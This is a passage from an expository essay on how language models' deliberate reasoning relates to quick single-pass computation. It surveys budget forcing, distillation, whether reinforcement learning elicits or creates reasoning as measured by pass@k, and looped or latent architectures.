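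The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors, or about 7 processor-hours. By the rule of thumb above, the original training of a 32-billion-parameter model takes around 130,000 processor-hours per trillion tokens, and such models are trained on trillions. Yet the short training raised accuracy on AIME from 26.7 to 50 percent. Only 53.6 percent of the solutions in the training set were correct, so the model can't have been learning mainly from correct answers. It was probably learning to work by trying an approach, questioning it and continuing.

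Muennighoff and colleagues think the original training had already given the model the ability to reason and that their examples merely activated it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) agrees that the capability was latent, though researchers dispute how much such training adds. The low cost was also partly due to the use of other models. Gemini's developers had already paid for the training that enabled it to write those chains, and choosing the examples required several other models. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 examples at random from the better-formatted ones, the model scored only 36.7 percent on AIME.

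They also controlled the length of the model's reasoning from outside, a technique they call budget forcing. To stop the reasoning, a program inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to give its best answer. To extend the reasoning, the program blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted the letter r in "raspberry", got 2 and tried to stop. The added "Wait" made it reread the question and correct its answer to 3.

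With up to six extensions, accuracy on AIME rose from 50 to 56.7 percent, a small gain of two problems out of 30, and then levelled off. Blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. In a separate comparison, the model solved one more problem when it was extended twice with "Wait" than when it was extended twice with "Hmm". The model evidently had some ability to find its mistakes that it didn't use unprompted, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

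Longer reasoning can also go with lower accuracy. In another test, Muennighoff and colleagues kept sampling answers until the reasoning was shorter than a given limit. Accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suspect that short chains of reasoning often come from attempts that were on the right track from the start, while long ones come from attempts that went wrong and had to backtrack. If so, a long chain can be a sign that the model made a mistake, even though the extra reasoning can also help correct it.

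In budget forcing, a program outside the model decides when the model should reconsider. It adds "Wait" whether or not there is an error, like a teacher who asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, and the model has to find any error itself. Reinforcement learning trained R1 both to decide when to reconsider and to look for errors.

### Turning slow answers into fast ones

Much as practice turns people's procedures into intuitions, AI researchers have improved programs' quick responses by training them on the results of slow ones.

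In 2017, Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber introduced Expert Iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A quick "apprentice" network suggests moves in a game, and a slower "expert" uses those suggestions to search through possible continuations. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert's choices, its better suggestions improve the expert's next search, and the cycle repeats.

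DeepMind's AlphaZero, from the same year, used this approach to learn chess, shogi and Go. Its network processed a position once and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. A search program ran the network hundreds of times on positions that might follow, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training moved the network's probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and its estimates towards the actual results.

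AlphaZero is a clear case of slow thinking built from quick judgements, as the composition claim describes. But people wrote the search program that combined those judgements. A reasoning model has to learn how to combine them, and it has no exact rules for what follows from each step. Zelikman and colleagues cite Expert Iteration as an inspiration for STaR, in which a check on the final answer replaces the expert. That check never improves, whereas AlphaZero's search gets stronger as its network does.

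STaR also trains the model to write better chains of reasoning, rather than to do without them. DeepSeek did the same when it used R1's examples to pass its abilities on to smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 800,000 of these examples reached 72.6 percent on AIME, but it still reasoned at length. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Ping Yu and three colleagues tried to remove the chains by training a model to give directly the answers it had previously reached through intermediate text.

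*Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) does something similar with hidden thoughts. It trains the model in stages, from easier to harder ways of reasoning, then uses reinforcement learning to return it to ordinary prediction without thoughts. *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026) also aims to internalise the chain of thought. Learning from its own outputs can make a model reason worse, and *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) investigates why.

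Quick responses can replace only some deliberation, because a single pass is limited. A model presumably can't learn to follow five cups through arbitrarily many swaps without writing something down. Quick responses also need their own training, because learning to write the steps doesn't automatically improve direct answers.

### Two modes in one model

Some developers now train a single model to answer either directly or after explicit reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes how LG trained its model EXAONE 4.0 to do this. LG trained the model on direct answers and explicit reasoning together, and then on preferences for answers that were correct, brief and in a consistent language. The training also included reinforcement learning and long tasks in which the model ran software tools and received the results.

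That feedback could extend training by results beyond maths problems with a single known answer, because a crash shows that a program is faulty. The preference for brevity is useful too, because rewards for correctness alone do little to make a model stop early. But a model with two modes still needs some way to choose between them. If the user chooses, the model directs its reasoning once it has begun but doesn't decide whether a question needs any.

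## Whether training creates reasoning or draws out what is there

Teaching R1-Zero to reason took far less computing than training its base model to predict text. Researchers explain this in two ways. Some think the base model could already reason, though rarely and unreliably, and that reinforcement learning got it to do so more often and at the right moments, which they call elicitation. Others think reinforcement learning built abilities the base model lacked. Which view is right affects what "a modest change" can mean in premise 4, because a little training may be enough only when earlier training has already supplied nearly everything needed.

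### Giving a model many attempts

A base model's first attempt at a problem is a poor guide to its abilities, because it may know a way to the answer but seldom take it. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time has a pass@1 of 2 percent, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99.4 percent.

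Experimenters don't know p, so they sample n attempts, count the c correct ones and work out how often a random choice of k attempts would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53 percent. Putting 2/10 into the simpler formula gives 49 percent, and on average that shortcut comes out too low.

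Training can raise a model's average pass@1 across several problems while lowering its average pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10 percent of the time, so its pass@1 is 10 percent and its pass@256 is nearly 100 percent. If training raises its success rate to 90 percent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, its average pass@1 rises to 45 percent and its average pass@256 falls to 50 percent.

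A high k also makes lucky correct answers more likely. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time, and 1,024 guesses about 64 percent. Models don't guess blindly, but a flawed chain of thought that reaches the right number still counts as correct. Programming problems are a safer test because few programs pass a whole set of checks by accident.

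### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

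Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
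| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt at a new problem, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the model solved about 43 fewer than the base model. When trained with another algorithm, Reinforce++, however, it solved 69.7 percent with 256 attempts, slightly more than the base model. The training was also short compared with R1-Zero's, which ran for more than 8,000 steps, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether longer training could eventually put the trained model ahead.

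A base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. They conclude that current training makes a model find good solutions more efficiently but doesn't give it new ways of reasoning. Imitating a stronger model's chains of thought, however, let a model solve many more problems than its base model could.

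Yue and colleagues tested how much of the base models' success was luck by reading the chains of reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models solved less than 5 percent of the time. The base model produced at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such problems in school maths and for five of six on AIME.

One of the chains the paper prints as correct contains two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the listed items. The base model first gets a negative number, rejects this as impossible and tries again. In its last attempt, it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then works out 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905, and still reaches the right answer, 73. The base model did check its work without any reinforcement learning, but it also needed some luck to get the answer right.

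*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if its chain of thought is also correct. The paper concludes that training does promote correct reasoning, even though the reward depends only on the answer. This is plausible, since sound reasoning leads to right answers more reliably than unsound reasoning. But the measure needs a reliable judge of the chains, and a judge can easily miss errors that cancel out.

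### Getting the gains without the training

If a base model already has the abilities, it should be possible to bring them out in other ways. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to make base models perform like the reasoning models that developers had trained from them. Their method had three steps:

1. They used a small network to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's chains into 5 to 15 kinds, according to what each sentence does in the reasoning.
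2. For each kind, they looked for a direction in the base model's activations that makes the base model reason in that way when a program pushes the activations along it.
3. They ran both models on the same text. Where the two agreed on the next token, the program wrote it. Where they disagreed, the reasoning model's activations determined the kind of step, the program pushed the base model in the matching direction, and the base model produced the token.

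For the four of the nine reasoning models that were trained by reinforcement learning alone, the combination recovered about 76 percent of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model, averaged over three sets of maths problems. The program needed to intervene at only 5 to 12 percent of tokens. When it chose the kind of step at random in two of the pairs, the combination recovered 20 to 28 percent of the gap.

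Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already take. In the terms of the composition claim, the base model has the operations, and training improves the choice among them. The result is weaker on the two harder problem sets, where the two largest of these pairs recovered only 49 to 60 percent of the difference. The choices were also made by a fully trained reasoning model that ran beside the base model throughout, and the researchers had tuned the directions to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens.

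The method recovered only 11 percent for four models that had learned by imitating R1's chains. Venhoff and colleagues infer that imitation teaches new kinds of step, though they acknowledge that their directions may be worse at capturing what imitation teaches. Their inference is hard to reconcile with the s1 experiment, whose designers thought that imitating 1,000 chains had merely activated an existing ability.

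Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used base models without training them to reason. If training only makes a base model's likely answers more likely, favouring those answers during sampling might give the same benefit. They therefore sampled whole answers x in proportion to p(x)^α instead of the base model's own probability p(x), usually with α = 4.

Programs often sharpen the probabilities of each token separately, which doesn't have the same effect as sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose a solution can begin with algebra, which leads to one complete answer with probability 0.4, or with trial and error, which leads to three with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, sharpening only the first choice compares 0.4² = 0.16 with 0.6² = 0.36 and favours trial and error. Sharpening whole answers compares 0.4² = 0.16 with 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 and favours algebra, because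 the result depends on how probability is divided among the answers that follow each beginning.

No program can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du's program starts with a draft and has the model rewrite it from a random point. It keeps or rejects the new version according to a rule that depends on how probable the model finds the two versions, and repeats this ten times for each block of text. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the reinforcement learning used only maths problems:

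| Method | Maths | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Sharpening each token | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpening whole answers | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Even sharpening the model's probabilities one token at a time produced two-thirds of the improvement in maths that reinforcement learning did. Part of what looks like learning to reason may therefore be learning to avoid unlikely tokens. Sharpening the probabilities of whole answers took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a way to do it 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

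The method seems to have limits on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tried it with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. Accuracy was 10 percent, the same as with ordinary sampling. Over all the AIME problems in the test, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent. A base model's most probable text isn't always its best reasoning. Nobody has shown that sampling alone could produce anything like R1-Zero's improvement on AIME, though that improvement came from a far larger model.

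### What pre-training had already supplied

If reinforcement learning mostly draws out what a model already has, the same training should help some models more than others. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave identical training to two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The models practiced Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models scored low at first, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama only 30 percent.

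Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' text: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training. As Qwen's accuracy rose, it checked and backtracked more. Later it stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked.

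The researchers then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce Countdown solutions that displayed these habits, and fine-tuned Llama on them. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama did as well as Qwen, even when all the solutions it had imitated were wrong. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens didn't help, so Llama needed the habits and not just room for more passes.

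A base model might get habits such as checking and backtracking from its training text, though Gandhi and colleagues found them rare even in the 200,000 documents they examined from two collections of mathematical text. They picked out documents that did contain the habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on the resulting 8.3 million tokens. Reinforcement learning then brought Llama about level with Qwen. A control version of Llama was trained on documents with little sign of the habits, rewritten in the same format, and improved only a little.

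These experiments explain elicitation better than the pass@k results do. Reinforcement learning can strengthen backtracking only if the model sometimes backtracks and then succeeds. Gandhi and colleagues don't establish why Qwen already had these habits. Checking may also matter less in tasks that require less trial and error. But the results fit Frankish's view that the habits of deliberation have to come from a culture.

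### Learning to chain operations

It is hard to tell whether a mathematical skill is new to a model, because its training text may contain something similar. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem with an artificial task in which a model must predict what a function does to a string of letters. In a made-up example, f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter, so f(cat) is "tac" and g(f(cat)) is "tacc".

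The model first learned the separate functions by predicting text. In a shorter account of the work, Yuan and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning on separate functions made the model better at those functions but didn't enable it to combine them, whereas reinforcement learning on simple combinations did. The model could then handle new pairs, and chains of more than two functions, which it had never practised. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training by prediction on the same data had none of these effects.

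This study comes closest to testing the composition claim in a machine. The model could already perform each operation, but it had to learn separately how to pass the result of one to the next. Yuan and colleagues call this a new skill and compare learning it to how people acquire skills. A supporter of elicitation could answer that any model trained on ordinary text has chained operations before, so this one only had to do the same with unfamiliar functions.

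*Select and Improve* (2026) gives this answer some support. Its experiments used problems that chain several calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's performance on problems with three to five parts if its fine-tuning had included problems with two parts. There was no improvement if the fine-tuning had included no chained problems, even though the model could do each part. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

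Both studies found that practising skills separately isn't enough for models to learn to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned pairs of maths skills by reinforcement learning, often reaching more than 69 percent accuracy on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) therefore recommends training on tasks that combine skills, and finds that this improves the separate skills too.

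### How the results could fit together

Yuan and colleagues object that the unfavourable pass@k results hold only for tasks on which the base model already does well when given many attempts. The base model did do well on at least one of Yue and colleagues' benchmarks, solving 96.2 percent of the problems within 256 attempts, so training could hardly have added anything there.

According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), other researchers have found substantial gains in pass@k after training. The paper suggests that training makes individual steps more reliable, and that this allows a model to complete long chains that were previously out of reach. Suppose a model gets each step right 60 percent of the time and training raises this to 95:

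| Steps in the problem | Before, pass@1 | Before, pass@256 | After, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | almost 100% | 77% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 1% | 36% |

The training seems only to have made an existing ability more dependable on the short problem, but to have created an ability from almost nothing on the long one. The change to the model is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from a pass@k curve alone whether training creates reasoning.

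The example also helps explain how far the base model limits training. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that these training methods make no progress if the base model can't produce any correct answers. But practice on short problems can enable a model to solve longer ones, as it did when GPT-J learned addition. The survey concludes that training mostly makes models succeed more often at tasks the base model can already do, and may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its ability.

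Evidence from inside the models mostly favours elicitation. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the parameters change in a nearly straight line during training, and infers that training mainly strengthens approaches that became dominant early on. However, linear change in the parameters could still produce new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changes the probabilities of the model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also finds that some features related to reasoning already exist in the base model and grow stronger with training. But it identifies 13 other features that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training and a significant one by the end.

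Most of these experiments used short training on familiar kinds of maths problem, and the evidence favours the view that such training draws out reasoning the model already has. That evidence is weaker for long chains of reasoning and new combinations of steps, where learning to perform old steps reliably and connect them may be a new ability.

### Modest compared with what?

If reinforcement learning mainly elicits existing abilities, it is also a modest change in that it relies on steps the base model can already take. But it is modest only because it is the last stage of an enormous project. The 8.3 million tokens that changed Llama's prospects are less than a millionth of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train its base model, and training on them would presumably have achieved nothing without a capable base model.

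If training builds new abilities, it accounts for more of a model's reasoning, and the amount of training needed may grow with the length and variety of the chains the model has to learn. The model still wouldn't need a new kind of component. Yuan and colleagues' model learned to chain functions with the same layers it had used for single ones, as the composition claim would lead us to hope.

If training elicits reasoning the model already had, the change looks smaller and is also a weaker example of Type 2 reasoning built from Type 1. The argument assumes a model that starts with only something like quick thinking, but a base model that writes "there is an error in our calculations" and tries again has already picked up some habits of deliberation from human writing. A cleaner test would start with a base model that had never been trained on examples of checking or backtracking, which none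 of these studies had. Even Gandhi and colleagues' control version of Llama, which improved very little, had presumably been trained on some of both originally.

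## Changes to the architecture: recurrence, latent steps and added modules

Prompting and reinforcement learning don't change a language model's architecture, but other approaches do. For those approaches, whether premise 4 holds depends on how much researchers have to add. The changes range from one altered connection to several extra programs. Most give the model a new way to store intermediate results, a new way to direct its steps, or both.

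### Feeding a thought back in

When a model writes a step, it discards most of what it has just computed. The last layer produces a long list of numbers, h, but the next pass receives only the chosen token as its new input. (Later passes can still look up activations at earlier positions, but a result from the last layer can't get back to the first.)

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed the choice of token. Their method, Coconut, is a form of latent reasoning, in which a model does extra computation in its activations without writing it down. It works like this:

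1. The model reads the question in the usual way.
2. The program takes h from the last position and gives it to the first layer as the next input, in the place where a token's numbers would go.
3. The model runs again and produces a new h, which the program feeds back in the same way.
4. After a set number of these latent steps, the model returns to writing tokens and gives its answer.

This adds no layers and hardly any parameters, but the model has to learn to use it. Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with latent steps, later the first two, and so on, and scored the model only on the text that remained. These are some of their results:

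| Method | School maths | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's training, with pause tokens instead of latent steps | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's training, with nothing instead of latent steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Latent steps without the gradual training | 14.4% | 76.1% |

The logic puzzles give a network of made-up facts, such as that every grimpus is a rorpus, and the model has to find the chain that leads to the right conclusion. Hao and colleagues argue that a latent step can keep several branches open at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one. In their example, the model gave its favoured branch a probability of 0.33 after the first latent step, but after the next it gave 0.87 to a continuation of a different branch.

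That may be how Coconut solves the puzzles, but it can't explain much of the improvement, because models given the same gradual training did almost as well with nothing fed back. The maths results are better evidence for latent steps, because Coconut scored 10 points more than the version with pause tokens. It still did worse than a model that wrote out its steps, though it generated only a third as many tokens.

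Latent steps also gave the model little control over its reasoning. The experimenters fixed the number of steps, although letting a small trained classifier decide when to stop worked about as well. The model also needed written solutions to learn to use latent steps. Without those solutions, it did no better than a model that answered immediately.

Latent reasoning of this kind has remained an experiment on small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied Coconut and a related method, CODI, in models with up to 4 billion parameters. CODI trains a model's latent steps to match the activations of a model that writes out its steps.

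### Running the same layers again

A larger change is to build a model that sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe such a model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Two layers turn the input into activations e. A block of four layers, R, then updates a state s, which starts out random:

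sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁).

On each turn of the loop, the block takes the input and its own previous result and computes a new result, which replaces the old one. After the loop, two layers turn the final result into probabilities for the next token. With 32 turns, the input passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, but the model stores parameters for only eight.

Looping could help a model track the five cups. A model can follow 1,024 swaps in one pass by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs over ten rounds. The first round leaves 512 combined swaps, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. An ordinary model needs separate layers for each round, but a looped model could in principle learn a single round and repeat it. For 2,048 swaps, it would need one more round but no more parameters. Looping removes the theoretical limit on a single pass only if the number of rounds can grow with the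 problem.

A loop could also help with facts that a model stores in the wrong order, such as the name of Russ's wife and her birthplace, because another turn gives it a second chance to use the earlier layers. (Balesni and colleagues found that the order of the layers didn't explain their models' failures, so this might not be enough.)

Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. More passes through its repeated layers improved its results on reasoning tests, up to a level of computation comparable to that of a 50-billion-parameter model. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) found that a model that runs a few layers repeatedly did nearly as well as an ordinary model of the same total depth on tasks such as addition. They also proved that a looped model can imitate a chain of thought, using one pass for each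 step.

The largest of these efforts is Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. They trained models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens, and on many tests these models matched ordinary ones with up to 12 billion parameters. The looped models didn't seem to store more facts than others of their size, but they were better at combining them. They also learned during training how many loops to run, which is a simple form of control.

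These models gain a working memory that they can overwrite, unlike a written chain of thought, but that people can't easily read. A loop is a small change to the architecture because it needs few parameters and no new kind of layer, but both teams trained their models from scratch, repeating the whole first stage of training.

### Very small models with loops

Some researchers have tried loops without a language model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, which has only 27 million parameters. One of its two recurrent parts updates slowly and is meant to plan, while the other updates quickly and works out details. The model did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

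The separate slow and quick parts seem to have contributed little to this result. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), an analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that an ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well in place of the two-part design. An outer loop, in which the model repeatedly refines its own answer, contributed much more, as did training on altered copies of the puzzles. Much of the score also came from training on the example pairs of the same puzzles the model was tested on.

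In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the division into two parts. Her Tiny Recursive Model uses one two-layer network, f, with about 7 million parameters. Given a puzzle x, a current answer y and some private notes z, it computes

z ← f(x, y, z)

several times, then revises the answer with

y ← f(y, z),

and starts again. It scored about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

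The Tiny Recursive Model is close to a minimal example of the composition claim, because it repeats one quick operation and adds only memory for its current answer and intermediate results. But it learns one kind of puzzle at a time and has none of the broad knowledge that makes a language model's forward pass resemble intuition, so we can't conclude from it that the same loop would turn a general model into a general reasoner.

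### Memory outside the model

Engineers can also leave a model as it is and improve the program around it, often called a harness. The harness passes information to the model, carries out its actions and determines how much of a long history the model can still read.

Suppose a model plays small games whose rules it has to discover, so remembering what earlier moves did is useful. The model wins few of the games with a harness that drops the oldest moves when the history gets long, but nearly all of them with a harness that keeps a summary of those moves.

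Such a result would suggest that the same model parameters can produce much better performance when the model is run differently. Someone who saw only the lower score might conclude that the model lacked some ability to explore or plan, when much of the trouble came from how the harness handled the model's history.

A difference in results between the two harnesses wouldn't show that memory alone caused it. Managing a history includes choosing what to keep, shorten and discard, which is closer to control than to storage. The two harnesses might also differ in how much computing the model used. And the developer might have trained the model to work with the second harness, in which case part of the difference would come from the model. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to give the model the same amount of stored text each time and vary only how the harness selects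 it.

### Fast and slow solvers

The designs described so far reuse the model's own processing. Other researchers think deliberation needs a different kind of component. Sun (2024), in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, argues that language models correspond to human intuition and instinct, and that a complete mind also needs explicit processes that manipulate symbols. He distinguishes the two by how they represent information rather than by speed.

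His evidence for the likeness to intuition includes a study in which a language model correctly answered 74.5 percent of questions about other people's false beliefs, compared with 82.7 percent for people. He argues for a symbolic component on the grounds that intuition doesn't give people rigorous logic or the ability to combine familiar ideas freely in new ways.

Sun's own architecture, Clarion, contains both kinds of process. Its implicit level consists of neural networks, and its explicit level consists of symbolic rules. Clarion can derive an explicit rule from successful actions learned at the implicit level. In Logan's theory, practice works in the opposite direction, as people start with a procedure and end up with an intuition.

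Reasoning models have weakened the case for a separate symbolic part. Sun relies on studies of models that predate o1, including one that concluded GPT-4 could capture fast processes but not slow ones. R1-Zero, which has no symbolic component, later became much better at long mathematical problems. Unlike a logic program with sound rules, it can still draw invalid inferences, but so can people.

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, a 2025 article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes SOFAI, another system that keeps Type 1 and Type 2 reasoning separate. A fast solver that relies on past experience always answers first. A separate program, the metacognitive agent, then checks the fast solver's confidence, its past performance and the time left. If the answer isn't good enough, the agent calls a slow solver. When an imperfect answer is acceptable, it calls the slow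 solver only if the expected improvement justifies the extra time.

In one test, SOFAI had to cross a grid to an unknown goal while avoiding penalties. These are the averages over 500 routes on each of ten grids:

| Solver | Length of route | Penalty | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 21.6 | 622 | 26 |
| Slow only | 11.5 | 208 | 236 |
| SOFAI | 16.3 | 156 | 100 |

SOFAI's combination of a fast and a slow solver had a lower average penalty than either solver alone and took less than half the slow solver's time, though the results varied widely from route to route. The article claims that SOFAI did better than either solver on every measure, but in its own figures the slow solver found shorter routes and the fast solver took less time.

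SOFAI often used the slow solver at first, but after about 150 routes it used the fast one more. This resembles Logan's account of practice quite closely, because the fast solver simply looked up which stored move had worked best. After every 25 routes, the metacognitive agent also reviewed some of the latest ones. It replaced everything from the fast solver's first move onwards with the slow solver's choices and checked whether the result was better.

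In another test, the fast solver was a small language model trained to write plans, and the slow one was a conventional planning program. The metacognitive agent simulated each plan and called the planning program if the plan didn't reach all its goals. According to the article, the combination did better than the language model alone on every measure.

SOFAI decides when to deliberate by setting a threshold for confidence, much as De Neys thinks people do. But its slow solver isn't made of fast ones, so its success doesn't support the composition claim. The approach is also a modest change only where someone has already written a good slow solver, as they have for planning how to move blocks but not for writing a history essay.

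Conway-Smith and West (2023), in *System-1 and System-2 realized within the Common Model of Cognition*, doubt that the two kinds of thinking need separate components. The Common Model summarizes what many computer models of the human mind have in common. Its "if this, then do that" rules respond to whatever is in working memory. The system acts at once if the right rule is available; otherwise, other rules retrieve facts from memory and combine them, which takes more cycles. Conway-Smith and West therefore treat System 1 and System 2 as a spectrum in which slow, effortful thinking uses more cycles of the same mechanism.

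That fits the composition claim well but fits poorly with the usual definition of Type 1 processing, since even the quickest rule responds to the contents of working memory. But the Common Model requires this by design. It shows that a single architecture could produce both kinds of thinking, but not whether the brain has that architecture.

### Planning with a model of the world

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposes an agent with a separate module for imagination, called a world model. The agent can act in two ways, which he compares to System 1 and System 2. In the quick mode, it goes straight from perception to action. In the slow mode, it proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts what each would lead to, and another module scores the predicted results. The agent then changes the series to improve the score before acting.

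The world model provides something like cognitive decoupling, because its predictions stay separate from the agent's estimate of the actual situation. LeCun's agent would have a single world model, which another part sets up for each task. He suggests that a similar arrangement might explain why people can deliberate about only one thing at a time.

The slow mode still consists largely of quick predictions made one after another, as in AlphaZero. LeCun's agent therefore needs several new parts but not a separate system for deliberate thought. The paper is a proposal and doesn't test the whole design. AlphaZero had exact rules to predict what would follow each move, but an agent in the everyday world would have to learn to predict what follows its actions, and its errors could add up over a long plan.

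### A language model as inner speech

Sun and the designers of SOFAI assign Type 1 reasoning to the language model, whereas the philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, suggests using it for Type 2 reasoning, as the inner speech of a larger agent.

He thinks that a model trained only to predict text can't be an agent by itself, because it has absorbed the conflicting views of millions of people and lacks lasting memories, stable goals, imagination and the executive control to follow a long plan. Other modules could supply what is missing, and the language model could coordinate them.

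Buckner argues that a language model in this position would acquire many of the properties of System 2. It produces one token at a time, so it would be serial and slower than modules that work in parallel. All the modules could read its output, so its sentences could direct what they do next. He draws on Vygotsky, as Frankish does, and on experiments in which repeating sentences made adults worse at combining different kinds of spatial information to find their way.

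Google's Inner Monologue robot is one of his examples. In a simulated task, a person asked it to put every block into a bowl of a different colour. One module described the scene in words, the language model chose a step, such as moving the yellow block to the blue bowl, and another module reported whether the step had worked. Each report went into the language model's prompt before the model chose the next step. When a block was too heavy to lift and the researchers hinted at the reason, the model proposed looking for a lighter one.

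He also discusses Tree of Thoughts, in which a search program has a language model propose several possible next steps, evaluates them and continues from the best. In the Game of 24, where players have to make 24 from four numbers, GPT-4 solved 74 percent of the problems with the search and 7.3 percent without it. The search program kept alternatives available, but people chose the search method, so the result shows less about what the model could direct by itself.

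Sun and Buckner disagree less than they seem to about which side the language model belongs on, because Sun's comparison fits a single forward pass and Buckner's fits the text that many passes produce. If the composition claim is right, the same model can fill both roles. But Buckner's proposal gives a reason to think that text alone isn't enough. Inner speech in people directs perception, imagery and memory as well as further speech, so if he is right, a model that only writes to itself lacks most of what inner speech is supposed to coordinate.

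### A workspace that nobody added

An engineer might want to add a global workspace. In global workspace theory, many specialised processes work in parallel in the brain, and a small amount of information at a time enters a shared space where all of them can use it. Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory, which is related to the serial router.

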